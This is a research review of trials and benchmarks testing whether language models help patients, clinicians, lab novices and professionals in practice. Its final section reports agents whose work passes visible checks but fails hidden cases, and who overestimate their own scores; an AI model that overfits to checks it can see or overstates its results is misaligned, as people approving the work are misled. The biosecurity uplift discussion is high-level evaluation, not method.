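*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help ordinary people work out what is wrong and what to do about it. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out with friends and a new mother who is constantly out of breath and exhausted. The study randomly assigned 1,298 people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source they liked, such as an online search. Participants had to name the likely condition and choose a next step, such as seeing a family doctor or going to the emergency department.

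The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Identified a relevant condition (%) | Chose the right next step (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models alone | 94.9 | 56.3 |
| People using the same models | under 34.5 | under 44.2 |

People who used a model did no better than the control group at identifying the condition or choosing the right next step. The next step usually matters more to a patient than the name of the condition, but the models on their own chose it correctly only a little more than half the time. Someone who followed their advice perfectly would still often have gone to the wrong place.

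The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* describes three problems in the conversations. Participants often didn't know what information the model needed. For instance, someone with a headache might not think to mention a stiff neck. Models also gave very different answers to slightly different questions. They often mixed good and bad advice in the same reply, and people couldn't tell them apart.

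The participants weren't ill, and it is hard to know how this affected the results. Someone with a real headache has more reason to keep asking questions and can check whether their neck is stiff. But the participants had an accurate description of their symptoms in front of them, which a frightened patient does not. The trial also covered only ten medical scenarios and measured people's choices, not their health.

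In the study, neither standard medical benchmarks nor conversations with simulated patients predicted the failures that occurred with real people. This is a problem for developers, because simulated patients are the obvious cheaper substitute for a trial with more than a thousand participants.

### Splitting up the 61 points

The models alone identified a relevant condition about 61 percentage points more often than the people who used them. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* divides this gap into steps, starting from the doctors' scenarios and making the test a little more realistic at each step.

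| What the figure measures | Relevant condition identified (%) | Loss (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model's answer to a complete scenario written by doctors | 95 | |
| Model's answer to a single message in a patient's words | 83 | 12 |
| Model's performance in a back-and-forth conversation | 64 | 19 |
| Person's own answer after using the model | 34 | 30 |

The 95% and 34% are the trial's results. The 83% and 64% come from a re-analysis of the trial in the later paper, which describes it in a few sentences without margins of error. The paper presents the breakdown as an illustration and warns that the numbers may not apply elsewhere.

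If the figures are roughly right, better benchmarks could reveal about half of the gap. Testers can check how a model handles messages that patients wrote, both in single replies and in conversations. The other 30 points are lost only when a person has to decide something after reading the model's replies, so measuring them takes an experiment with people. Users often had to pick the good advice out of a reply that also contained bad advice, so that loss isn't necessarily their fault.

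Each problem's share of the drop depends on the order in which the researchers introduced the steps. Suppose they had introduced the conversation first, with messages in a doctor's wording, and the models had scored 90% (an invented figure). The conversation would then account for 5 points of the 31-point drop. Switching to patients' wording would lower the score from 90% to 64%, so wording would account for 26 points instead of 12. A developer looking for the bigger problem would now pick wording instead of conversation. The order matters because the problems interact. A vague first message may do little harm in one exchange but much more if it sends a whole conversation in the wrong direction.

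The claim that half of the gap lies in how people used the answers also depends on subtracting percentages. In proportional terms, the models' score fell by about a third between the complete scenarios and the conversations (from 95% to 64%), then by almost half when people gave their own answers (from 64% to 34%), so the last step is clearly the largest.

Other evidence suggests that patients' wording matters. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five models and ten physicians judge whether patients could care for themselves at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. On the original descriptions, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority view 91.7% of the time, slightly more than the individual physicians did (90.5%). When the researchers rewrote the descriptions in more emotional or colloquial language, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 percentage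 points.

A rewrite might change the medical facts, so the team repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. In those cases, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 points across all types of rewriting and Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 13, while the physicians' rose by 0.8. GPT-4o wrote the altered descriptions, so they may not resemble the way patients write.

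### Models that have to request the tests

Hager and colleagues tested what happens when a model has to collect the facts itself. They used the records of 2,400 patients who came to an emergency department with abdominal pain and had one of four conditions: appendicitis, or inflammation of the gallbladder, the pancreas or pouches in the bowel. The model first saw only the patient's account of the illness. It could then request the results of a physical examination, laboratory tests and scans until it was ready to give a diagnosis. In a separate test, it received all the relevant information at the start, as in an exam.

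| Model | Accuracy with all information supplied (%) | Accuracy when it had to request information (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8 | 45.5 |
| Open Assistant | 67.8 | 54.9 |
| WizardLM | 65.1 | 53.9 |

Each model scored 11 to 13 points lower when it had to request information. The models often reached a diagnosis without ordering examinations that medical guidelines require. WizardLM, for example, requested a physical examination for only 64% of patients.

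Even with all the information, the models diagnosed patients less accurately than doctors did. On 80 of the patients, four hospital doctors were correct about 90% of the time, and the models averaged 16 to 25 percentage points lower. Small changes in the instructions also affected the models' accuracy. When the researchers asked for the "main diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis", Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on inflamed bowel pouches rose by 7 percentage points, while WizardLM's accuracy on inflamed gallbladders fell by almost 11.

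Privacy rules prevented the team from sending the hospital data to companies such as OpenAI, so they could test only Llama 2 and models built from it. Llama 2 had matched ChatGPT on medical exams. But when Llama 2 Chat received a laboratory result and its normal range, it recognised only 26.5% of the low results as low. Such basic mistakes probably reflect the weakness of 2023's models. The drop in performance from having to collect information is more likely to matter for later models, because exams don't test that skill.

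### Doctors who had GPT-4 to help them

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 50 American doctors in late 2023, about half of them fully qualified and half still in specialist training. The doctors were randomly assigned to use either their usual resources, such as medical reference sites, or those resources plus GPT-4. They had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training.

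For each case, a doctor listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely, and suggested up to three next steps. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in gave points for every part. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, and the estimated difference was 2 points (interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on the same cases.

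The trial didn't test whether the doctors ignored good advice. Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have written poor prompts, while the researchers had carefully refined the one they used for GPT-4 alone. The review *Augmentation or erosion* lists other possibilities, such as doctors holding on to their first idea and dismissing suggestions that contradicted it, and notes that the trial measured none of them.

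GPT-4's 92% is also less certain than the doctors' scores because it comes from only three runs on six cases. Its lead over the doctors working without it could plausibly be from 2 to 30 points. The scoring may also have favored GPT-4, since a model can quickly write out every piece of evidence for and against three diagnoses, while a doctor with an hour for six cases may leave some out. Clinicians had prepared the cases, so GPT-4 did not have to interview anyone. For this reason, Goh and colleagues warn against reading the result as support for diagnosis without a doctor.

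*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a similar trial with a better result, in which 92 doctors worked through five cases that tested decisions about a patient's care. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (an interval of 2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case. The two trials may disagree less than they seem to, because a true gain of about 5 points would fit both intervals, and the smaller trial had too few doctors to detect it reliably. A model's list of things to consider may also be more useful for deciding on treatment. Both trials used written cases.

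### Health workers in Kano

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, tested a language model in two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025. Its 21 users were community health workers with a three-year diploma, who are often the only providers in rural clinics. Each one examined a patient, wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions, and could revise it after the model commented. Comparing the two versions shows how the model's advice changed the plan for the same patient.

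A physician then examined the same patient from scratch and provided the treatment, so the model's advice never affected anyone's care. Afterwards, the physician compared the health worker's two plans with their own, without knowing which was which.

After seeing the advice, the health workers changed the diagnosis for 41% of the 660 patients, the tests for 33% and the prescriptions for 54%. After 95% of the visits, they reported that the model had helped them provide better care. But the physicians saw almost no improvement. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the rate was only 0.9 points lower in the revised plans, well within the margin of error. The share of plans that missed a needed diagnosis did not change. The share that missed a needed medicine fell 2.5 points from 38%, while the number of tests with little clinical value rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

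For a check that didn't depend on anyone's opinion, the team offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to all patients with relevant symptoms in the groups for whom the tests made sense. About 11% of those in the anaemia group had abnormal results, and the health workers' original plans would have missed nearly all of them. With the model's advice, the health workers ordered anaemia tests for 14.5% of patients instead of 9.1%, but almost all the extra tests were for people who didn't have anaemia. The share of patients with undetected anaemia fell only from 10.0% to 9.8%. Tests for urinary tract infections followed the same pattern. The model did help reduce unnecessary malaria tests, from 54% of patients to 50%, in a group where under 3% had malaria.

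Abaluck and colleagues also asked academic physicians to judge 59 of the patients from the written notes. The team chose patients whose original plans seemed especially harmful or whose ratings had changed a lot, so the results don't describe the average patient.

| Who judged the same 59 patients | Original plans with an error (%) | Change after the model's advice (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Academic physicians, from the notes | 63 | −16 |
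| Physicians who had examined the patients | 93 | −4 (not significant) |

Patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure seem to explain much of the disagreement between the academics and the clinic physicians. The model often led health workers to recommend more care for these patients, and the academics expected that care to do more good than the clinic physicians expected. The academics had more training and may have judged the long-term risks better, but the clinic physicians had met the patients and may have had good reason to doubt that more aggressive treatment would work. The trial can't settle which group was right, but a test that relied only on experts reading the notes would have found a clear success.

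When the researchers filled in the missing information by giving the model the symptoms that the physician had recorded, its advice improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'. The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and the health workers followed about a third of them. They were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's.

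The model may have benefited a few patients in a way that the average does not show. The share of plans that the physicians rated as most harmful fell by about one percentage point, from 3%, although the evidence for this is weak. The physicians could guess somewhat better than chance which plans the model had influenced, and they tended to rate plans higher when they thought it had helped. Adjusting for these guesses hardly changed the results.

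### Penda Health's clinics in Kenya

The patients in Kano could not benefit from the model because the physicians treated them without it. Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult into its record system to comment on clinicians' notes during visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom et al., 2025) reports that, in a study of about 40,000 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. All the clinicians surveyed said that the tool improved their care.

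Reviewers had found those errors by reading patient records. Abaluck and colleagues point out that such a review can't account for what the clinician missed or didn't write down, so a randomized trial followed up with the patients themselves. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to have access to the tool, which ran on GPT-4o, and 51 to work without it. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025, and experts decided whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

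Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. The two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the other, and another had 90 and 585. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the result is compatible with a moderate benefit or none.

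As in Kano, people who read the notes saw a larger and much clearer improvement than other measures showed. Experts reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. When the clinician had the tool, the odds that they approved of the diagnosis were about 70% higher, as were the odds that they approved of the treatment plan.

This doesn't prove that only the paperwork improved. Suppose treatment errors cause half of all treatment failures, and the tool prevents 13% of those errors, as in the earlier study. If treatment fails for 2% of patients, the tool would prevent

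0.02 × 0.5 × 0.13 = 0.0013

or a little over one failure per 1,000 patients. The trial's own estimate ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to one more, so it had no chance of detecting an effect that small. Agweyu and colleagues report that finding modest differences in rare events such as hospital stays and deaths could take more than 100,000 patients. A small benefit might still be worth having, because the model cost about four US cents per patient and clinicians with the tool spent about 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics.

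Clinicians in the trial also often did not fully follow the tool's advice, even though the experts thought most of it was sound. The experts examined 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and considered 92% of its advice safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in the rest. The experts judged 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice to be unjustified.

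Penda already audited its clinicians' work and gave them regular feedback, which probably left less room for improvement than most clinics have. Fourteen days may also be too short to see the effects of better care for long-term conditions.

### Newer models and the use of medical knowledge

Developers have since released newer models than any in these trials. Hager and colleagues tested Llama 2 and models derived from it, and Goh and colleagues tested GPT-4. Penda's trial used GPT-4o, and the Oxford trial used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. The Kano trial ended in May 2025. Agweyu and colleagues say that newer versions are likely to reason better, and that their own results show performance at one point in time rather than a fixed limit.

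A newer model could close some of the gaps, but a higher exam score alone would do little. In the Oxford trial, the models already identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the doctors' scenarios. A perfect score would add only about 5 points, and would not by itself recover any of the 61 points lost when people used the models. A model could recover some of those points by asking patients for the facts they leave out and by giving one clear recommendation instead of a mixture, but neither skill affects its score on a licensing exam.

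Benchmarks can separate knowledge of medicine from its use on a patient. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, tested ten recent systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on Chinese-language questions of three kinds:

- 319 multiple-choice questions ask what a medical guideline recommends. The systems got between 311 and 318 of them right.
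- 852 short cases state the question and supply the facts needed to answer it. The systems earned 29% to 66% of the available points.
- 365 cases contain a real laboratory report and little else, so the system has to notice the problem itself. The systems earned 18% to 45%.

In the laboratory cases, physicians broke the ideal answer into steps. For a patient with fatty liver disease, for example, the system should pick out the relevant values, calculate a risk score, find the right guideline, apply it to the patient, and recommend what to do. The systems averaged 77% on picking out relevant information, but only 17% on finding the right evidence and 16% on the recommendations.

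These low scores partly reflect strict marking. To earn the points for evidence, a system had to state the rule and name a source for it, which a doctor giving sound advice might not do. Longer answers also tended to score higher, because they had more chances to include what the physicians wanted. The systems avoided the dangerous errors on the physicians' list about 95% of the time. Since the three kinds of questions also differ in format and marking, Zhao and colleagues caution that the falling scores don't measure difficulty alone. The results are still good evidence that near-perfect knowledge of guidelines is a poor predictor of how well a model will use them. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026) also found a pronounced gap between models' exam scores and their performance on decisions based on real hospital data.

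Researchers also disagree about whether doctors should use general models or specialised medical ones. According to Zhao and colleagues, Vishwanath and colleagues found that the leading general models beat specialised clinical tools on medical benchmarks, and critics replied that the benchmarks were too narrow. Feng and colleagues instead used real questions from patient care, had physicians from the matching specialty grade the answers, and found that a specialised tool scored highest.

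In Zhao's test, the two specialised systems came first and second overall. Baichuan-M4 led on the cases that stated the question, where OpenEvidence came seventh, but OpenEvidence led on the laboratory reports. Two systems are too few to show that specialised tools are generally better, and the team had to use OpenEvidence through its website, so it was not tested under the same conditions as the others.

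## Do high scores on biology tests mean that a novice can do the laboratory work?

A clinician who gets advice from a model mostly has to decide whether to follow it, but someone in a biology laboratory also has to carry it out by hand, often over days or weeks. This difference matters for safety because AI developers use written tests to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons.

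A high score on a biology test does not show that a novice could do the laboratory work with the model's help, because someone who has access to the knowledge may still be unable to use it. A low score is easier to interpret, because a model that knows less than specialists about why experiments fail is unlikely to be a good substitute for a specialist's help. According to a post for METR (2026) by a researcher who helped run the laboratory trial described below, companies relied on this reasoning until models began to beat experts on most biology tests.

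### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a nonprofit, developed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure whether a person or model can troubleshoot a difficult experiment. It has 322 questions, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. About three dozen leading experts took parts of it in 2025 and averaged 22%. The newest models covered in the 2026 article scored 55% to 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists. OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, outscored 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialties, according to METR.

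The experts' score looks low partly because the marking is strict. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, describe a format in which each question lists 4 to 10 statements and the test-taker has to pick out all the correct ones. Suppose a question has five statements and an expert judges each one correctly 74% of the time. If the judgments are independent, the chance of getting all five right is

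0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22

By the same calculation, a model that scores 60% gets each statement right about 90% of the time. Guessing raises scores much less than on an ordinary multiple-choice exam, because a random answer to five statements has a 1 in 32 chance of being right. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look things up, but they couldn't ask colleagues or use language models.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, notes that the VCT leaves out openly hazardous material and measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. Scores from different developers may not be comparable. Beam's developers, for example, used only the questions without images, which excluded 172 of the 279 questions in the version they describe.

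### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models' knowledge helps people who lack it. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between using several leading models and using only the internet. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, usually did one task under one condition.

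On the VCT, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without them, while experts scored 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 41.3% with models and 10.4% without them, while experts scored 31.0%. Experts scored higher than novices with models on a third test, 32.5% to 25.3%.

Zhang and colleagues report 4.16 times the accuracy (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this appears to be a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Overall accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, which is closer to 3.5 times. This is still a large gain and very unlikely to be due to chance.

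Novices did no better with models on one long task, scoring 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. All participants in that task were given the most important research paper on the subject. The researchers suspect that models could have helped most with finding the right literature, and that providing the paper removed that step.

Models working alone often did better than novices who used them, as in the medical trials. The novices were also overconfident. When those with models said they were 100% confident in an answer, they were right about 45% of the time. Overconfidence does more harm in a laboratory than on a written test, because acting on a wrong answer can waste a week.

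Earlier trials were less consistent. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a paper on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, includes two 2024 trials in its comparison, one with 15 teams and one by Anthropic with 30 experts. Neither found that AI significantly improved performance. In Anthropic's 2025 trials, participants did 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times as well with Claude Sonnet 4. Better models may explain the change, but the trials also differed in tasks and participants.

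### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Before 2026, the few published trials of hands-on work had ten participants or fewer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report a much larger trial, which the research nonprofit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters turned off. The other 76 could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked on their devices.

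Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They were given five tasks that represented stages of producing a virus but used low-risk materials. Each task had a goal but no instructions for reaching it, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Scientists who didn't know which group a participant was in judged the results. The main measure, registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks.

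Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

| | With models (%) | Internet only (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warm-up task | 82 | 78 |
| First core task | 69 | 55 |
| Second core task | 16 | 18 |
| Third core task | 18 | 12 |
| Extension task | 10 | 7 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2 | 6.6 |

Four participants with models and five without them completed the core sequence. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, although the difference on the first core task came close (p = 0.059). Participants with models also succeeded at that task about six days earlier than those without.

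Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps. At 21 of them, the share of participants who completed the step was larger in the group with models than in the group without. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same people are counted at every step. Someone who gets far in a task has also completed its earlier steps, so a few capable participants can put their group ahead at many steps.

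### What nine successes can show

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. Only nine participants in total did, so the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. Participants with models were 0.79 times as likely to finish as the internet group, but the interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

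The researchers also calculated how often a trial like this would detect a real benefit. If models doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.4%, the trial would find a significant difference only 36% of the time. If models tripled the odds, it would find one about three-quarters of the time.

Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants could have swung the main result, and the table supports this. If success at each core task were independent, about 2% of the group with models and 1% of the internet group would have completed all three. The actual rates were several times higher, so the successes were concentrated among a few people who did well at everything, and those people were assigned to groups at random.

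To use more of the data, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that combined results from all five tasks and allowed for differences in participants' skill. They estimated that access to AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance. The analysis suggests that a modest benefit is more likely than none and that a very large one is unlikely.

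The trial's results still surprised most specialists. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the results before they came out. The median prediction among all 77 was 12% success with the internet only and 27% with models. Virology experts were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were the closest, at 8% and 16%.

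### Practice, mistakes and time

A written question describes a failed experiment in a specialist's words, but a novice in the laboratory may not notice the failure or may not know what to tell the model, as happened with participants in the Oxford medical trial. Some skills, such as judging whether living cells look healthy, may be easier to learn by watching someone else. Participants in both groups of the laboratory study named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Those with access to models could send them photographs of their work, but 40% never did.

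The models also gave bad advice that novices couldn't recognise. Joe Torres, a senior author on the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Participants with models made their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but were about equally likely to request the right ones. Their belief that the models were helping fell between the second and eighth weeks, while participants without models became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

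Heavier use of the models did not predict success at the first core task. More time might have helped, since novices lost days to failed attempts and could start some tasks only after completing others. But the eight-week limit applied to both groups, so the trial can't show whether the benefit of AI would grow or shrink over a year.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) later found that some failures Hong and colleagues had attributed to laboratory work had begun at the computer. For the paper, a team from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND read the participants' conversations with models and their laboratory notebooks. The team focused on the second core task, which required people to choose the right materials and a method before doing any laboratory work.

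By the new count, only 29 people with access to AI models used materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) completed the task. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the correct materials, which put the success rate at 21% and suggested that most had failed at the hands-on part. But many of the 56 had requested several items, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones.

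This is good evidence that wrong choices, often based on wrong advice, caused part of the failure. It doesn't show that everyone would have had a 41% success rate with correct advice, because the people who made the right choices may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they say that the others might have failed anyway.

### Reassurance or warning?

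Torres thinks the trial should reduce concern about people with no scientific background. Even if AI makes success at a task 1.4 times as likely, few novices finish a difficult sequence of tasks. The trial also supplied the laboratory and materials, and simplified some of the work. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the researcher Steph Guerra calls getting information from a model one small step on a long path, with technical and practical barriers throughout. After learning the trial's results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

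Others see the trial as a warning. Luca Righetti, another senior author, told Hindustan Times that people should not dismiss the success of any novices. The researchers had expected the first core task to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but unaided novices did much better than expected, with 55% of the internet group succeeding. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites an argument that such barriers are overstated. It adds that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers.

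The two interpretations are largely compatible. The trial is fairly strong evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. It is weak evidence about trained people or models that make fewer mistakes.

### Reports on 2026 models

Anthropic found that biologists with doctorates who used its Mythos and Opus models worked much faster and wrote better plans for complex experiments than colleagues who had only the internet, according to Hindustan Times. But every plan contained errors that would have made the experiment fail. The models also tended to encourage unworkable ideas instead of suggesting alternatives. The tests covered only written plans, so they don't show whether an expert would have caught the errors in a laboratory.

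Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes in the 2025 conversations and cope better with poorly written requests. This removes one cause of the novices' failures, but novices still need practice. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 routine tasks in which models interpret raw laboratory data. OpenAI argues that earlier tests, built from images and charts chosen for scientific papers, may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous results of ordinary work. It reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol but that models still fall short. The new test is closer to laboratory work, but it measures models working alone, not novices using them.

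No laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have reported results by October 2026. Active Site had scheduled follow-up results for later in the year, and in November Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with newer models as future work. The forecasters expected 7% of people with models to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat. If the result is that close to the 2025 figure, a trial of the same size would again have difficulty detecting a difference.

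According to METR, the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. METR proposes running about two large trials a year to check how well the quicker written tests predict uplift. It also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good safeguards take months to develop.

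## Do tests built from real jobs predict real work better?

Trials like Active Site's take a long time, and a high exam score is weak evidence of practical skill. Since 2025, several organisations have tried an approach between the two, giving models tasks from paid jobs and judging the results by professional standards.

Economists usually track AI's effects through measures such as how many companies have adopted it. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) point out in *GDPval* that these measures lag behind the technology, since inventions such as electricity took decades to spread. They built OpenAI's GDPval benchmark to show earlier which work models could do. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested models on projects that freelancers had already completed. In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, which is meant to replace GDPval.

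| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | GDPx |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who wrote the tasks | Professionals, from their own past work | Freelancers, mostly from projects they had completed | 14 companies that sell training data to AI developers |
| Kind of work | Mostly research and writing, in 44 occupations | Mostly design, video, audio and architecture | 11 fields, including chip design, biology, finance and law |
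| What the model receives | Full instructions and any files it needs | The project brief and the client's files | A simulated workplace that it has to search |
| How grading works | Experts compare the work with a professional's | Human judges decide whether a client would accept it | Pass/fail or a sliding scale, depending on the field |
| Best score at release | 47.6% (September 2025) | 2.5% (October 2025) | 12% (November 2026) |
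| Latest score | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (mid-2026) | 12% |

### Three versions of a day's work

GDPval's 1,320 tasks take a professional seven hours on average. They include preparing a price quote for a medical equipment customer and writing a report on an insurance claim. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which, though they could sometimes guess because Grok's work occasionally included its name. The score is the share of comparisons that the model won or tied.

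The Remote Labor Index has 240 projects, and their creators reported spending an average of 29 hours on each. One project is to make a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company from a recorded voiceover. Judges compare the model's work with the freelancer's and accept it only if a reasonable client would have taken it as the finished job. The main measure, the automation rate, is the share of projects for which the model's work is accepted.

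In GDPx, models have to find the information they need. In its finance tasks, a model works on a mock deal to buy a snack company and has to search about 2,000 files, according to Under30CEO, a business website. The Turkish technology site Tamindir reports in *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* that Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance.

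Opus 5.5's 12% is an average score, not quite the share of tasks it completed. Menow's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT* explains that some fields use a sliding scale, and that the total averages three attempts and weights each field equally. Since Opus 5.5 scored zero in two of the 11 fields, it must have averaged almost 15% in the other nine. The companies that wrote the tasks sell data for improving models, so they have a commercial reason to choose tasks that current models fail.

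### Why one model can score 71% and 2.5%

The same model can do well on one of these tests and very badly on another. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval but 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. The pass mark can't explain much of this gap, because on both tests the model's work passes if it is at least as good as a professional's.

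The kind of work probably explains most of the difference in results. GDPval tasks usually end in text or an office document, while the freelance projects often require a model to operate design software and check how the result looks. For a project that included a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 delivered a convincing picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was untextured and misshapen, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

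Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* suggests another reason, which is that GDPval gives models detailed instructions while freelance clients leave much unsaid. But the Remote Labor Index's creators checked that each brief and its files contained enough information to do the job. Brand and Burnham say both tests supply only the necessary information, whereas office employees typically have to find it among many files and systems.

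Having to find the information probably matters more for GDPx. When OpenAI cut GDPval's prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data, GPT-5 did worse. APEX-Agents, a test built from tasks for bankers, consultants and lawyers, deliberately includes irrelevant files. The best model scored 30% on it in February 2026, when the best GDPval score was 74%. But the APEX-Agents tasks were also revised to make them harder for models, so having to find the information can't account for the whole difference.

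### Work that passes the checks an agent can see

An engineer can test a design only on the cases at hand and has to judge whether it will work on others. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI agents do this on 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. Agents had 4 to 18 hours per task and could see some example cases. The benchmark then scored their final work on hidden cases. A score of 0 represents the starting solution the agent received, and 100 is an estimate of the best achievable result.

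The three strongest models that the team compared this way averaged 64 on the example cases and 48 on the hidden ones. Across all 14 models, the average gap was 18 points. The team also had each model read the log of its own run and forecast both scores. The forecast gap was only about 5.5 points.

In one task, agents had to rebuild mechanical parts from drawings. The best attempt by Gemini 4 Argon scored a perfect 1.00 on each of two example parts but 0.14 and 0.00 on two hidden parts of the same kinds. On the software tasks, one attempt in seven passed every visible check and scored zero on the hidden ones. A company that approved such work because it passed the agent's own tests would have software that failed in use.

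Asking agents to check their work more carefully didn't help. Cole and colleagues gave finished runs on two tasks another hour, and told some of the agents to keep a change only if it did better on the example cases. Those agents left their work unchanged more often but scored no higher on the hidden cases. Checking against the same examples again can't reveal problems those examples don't contain.

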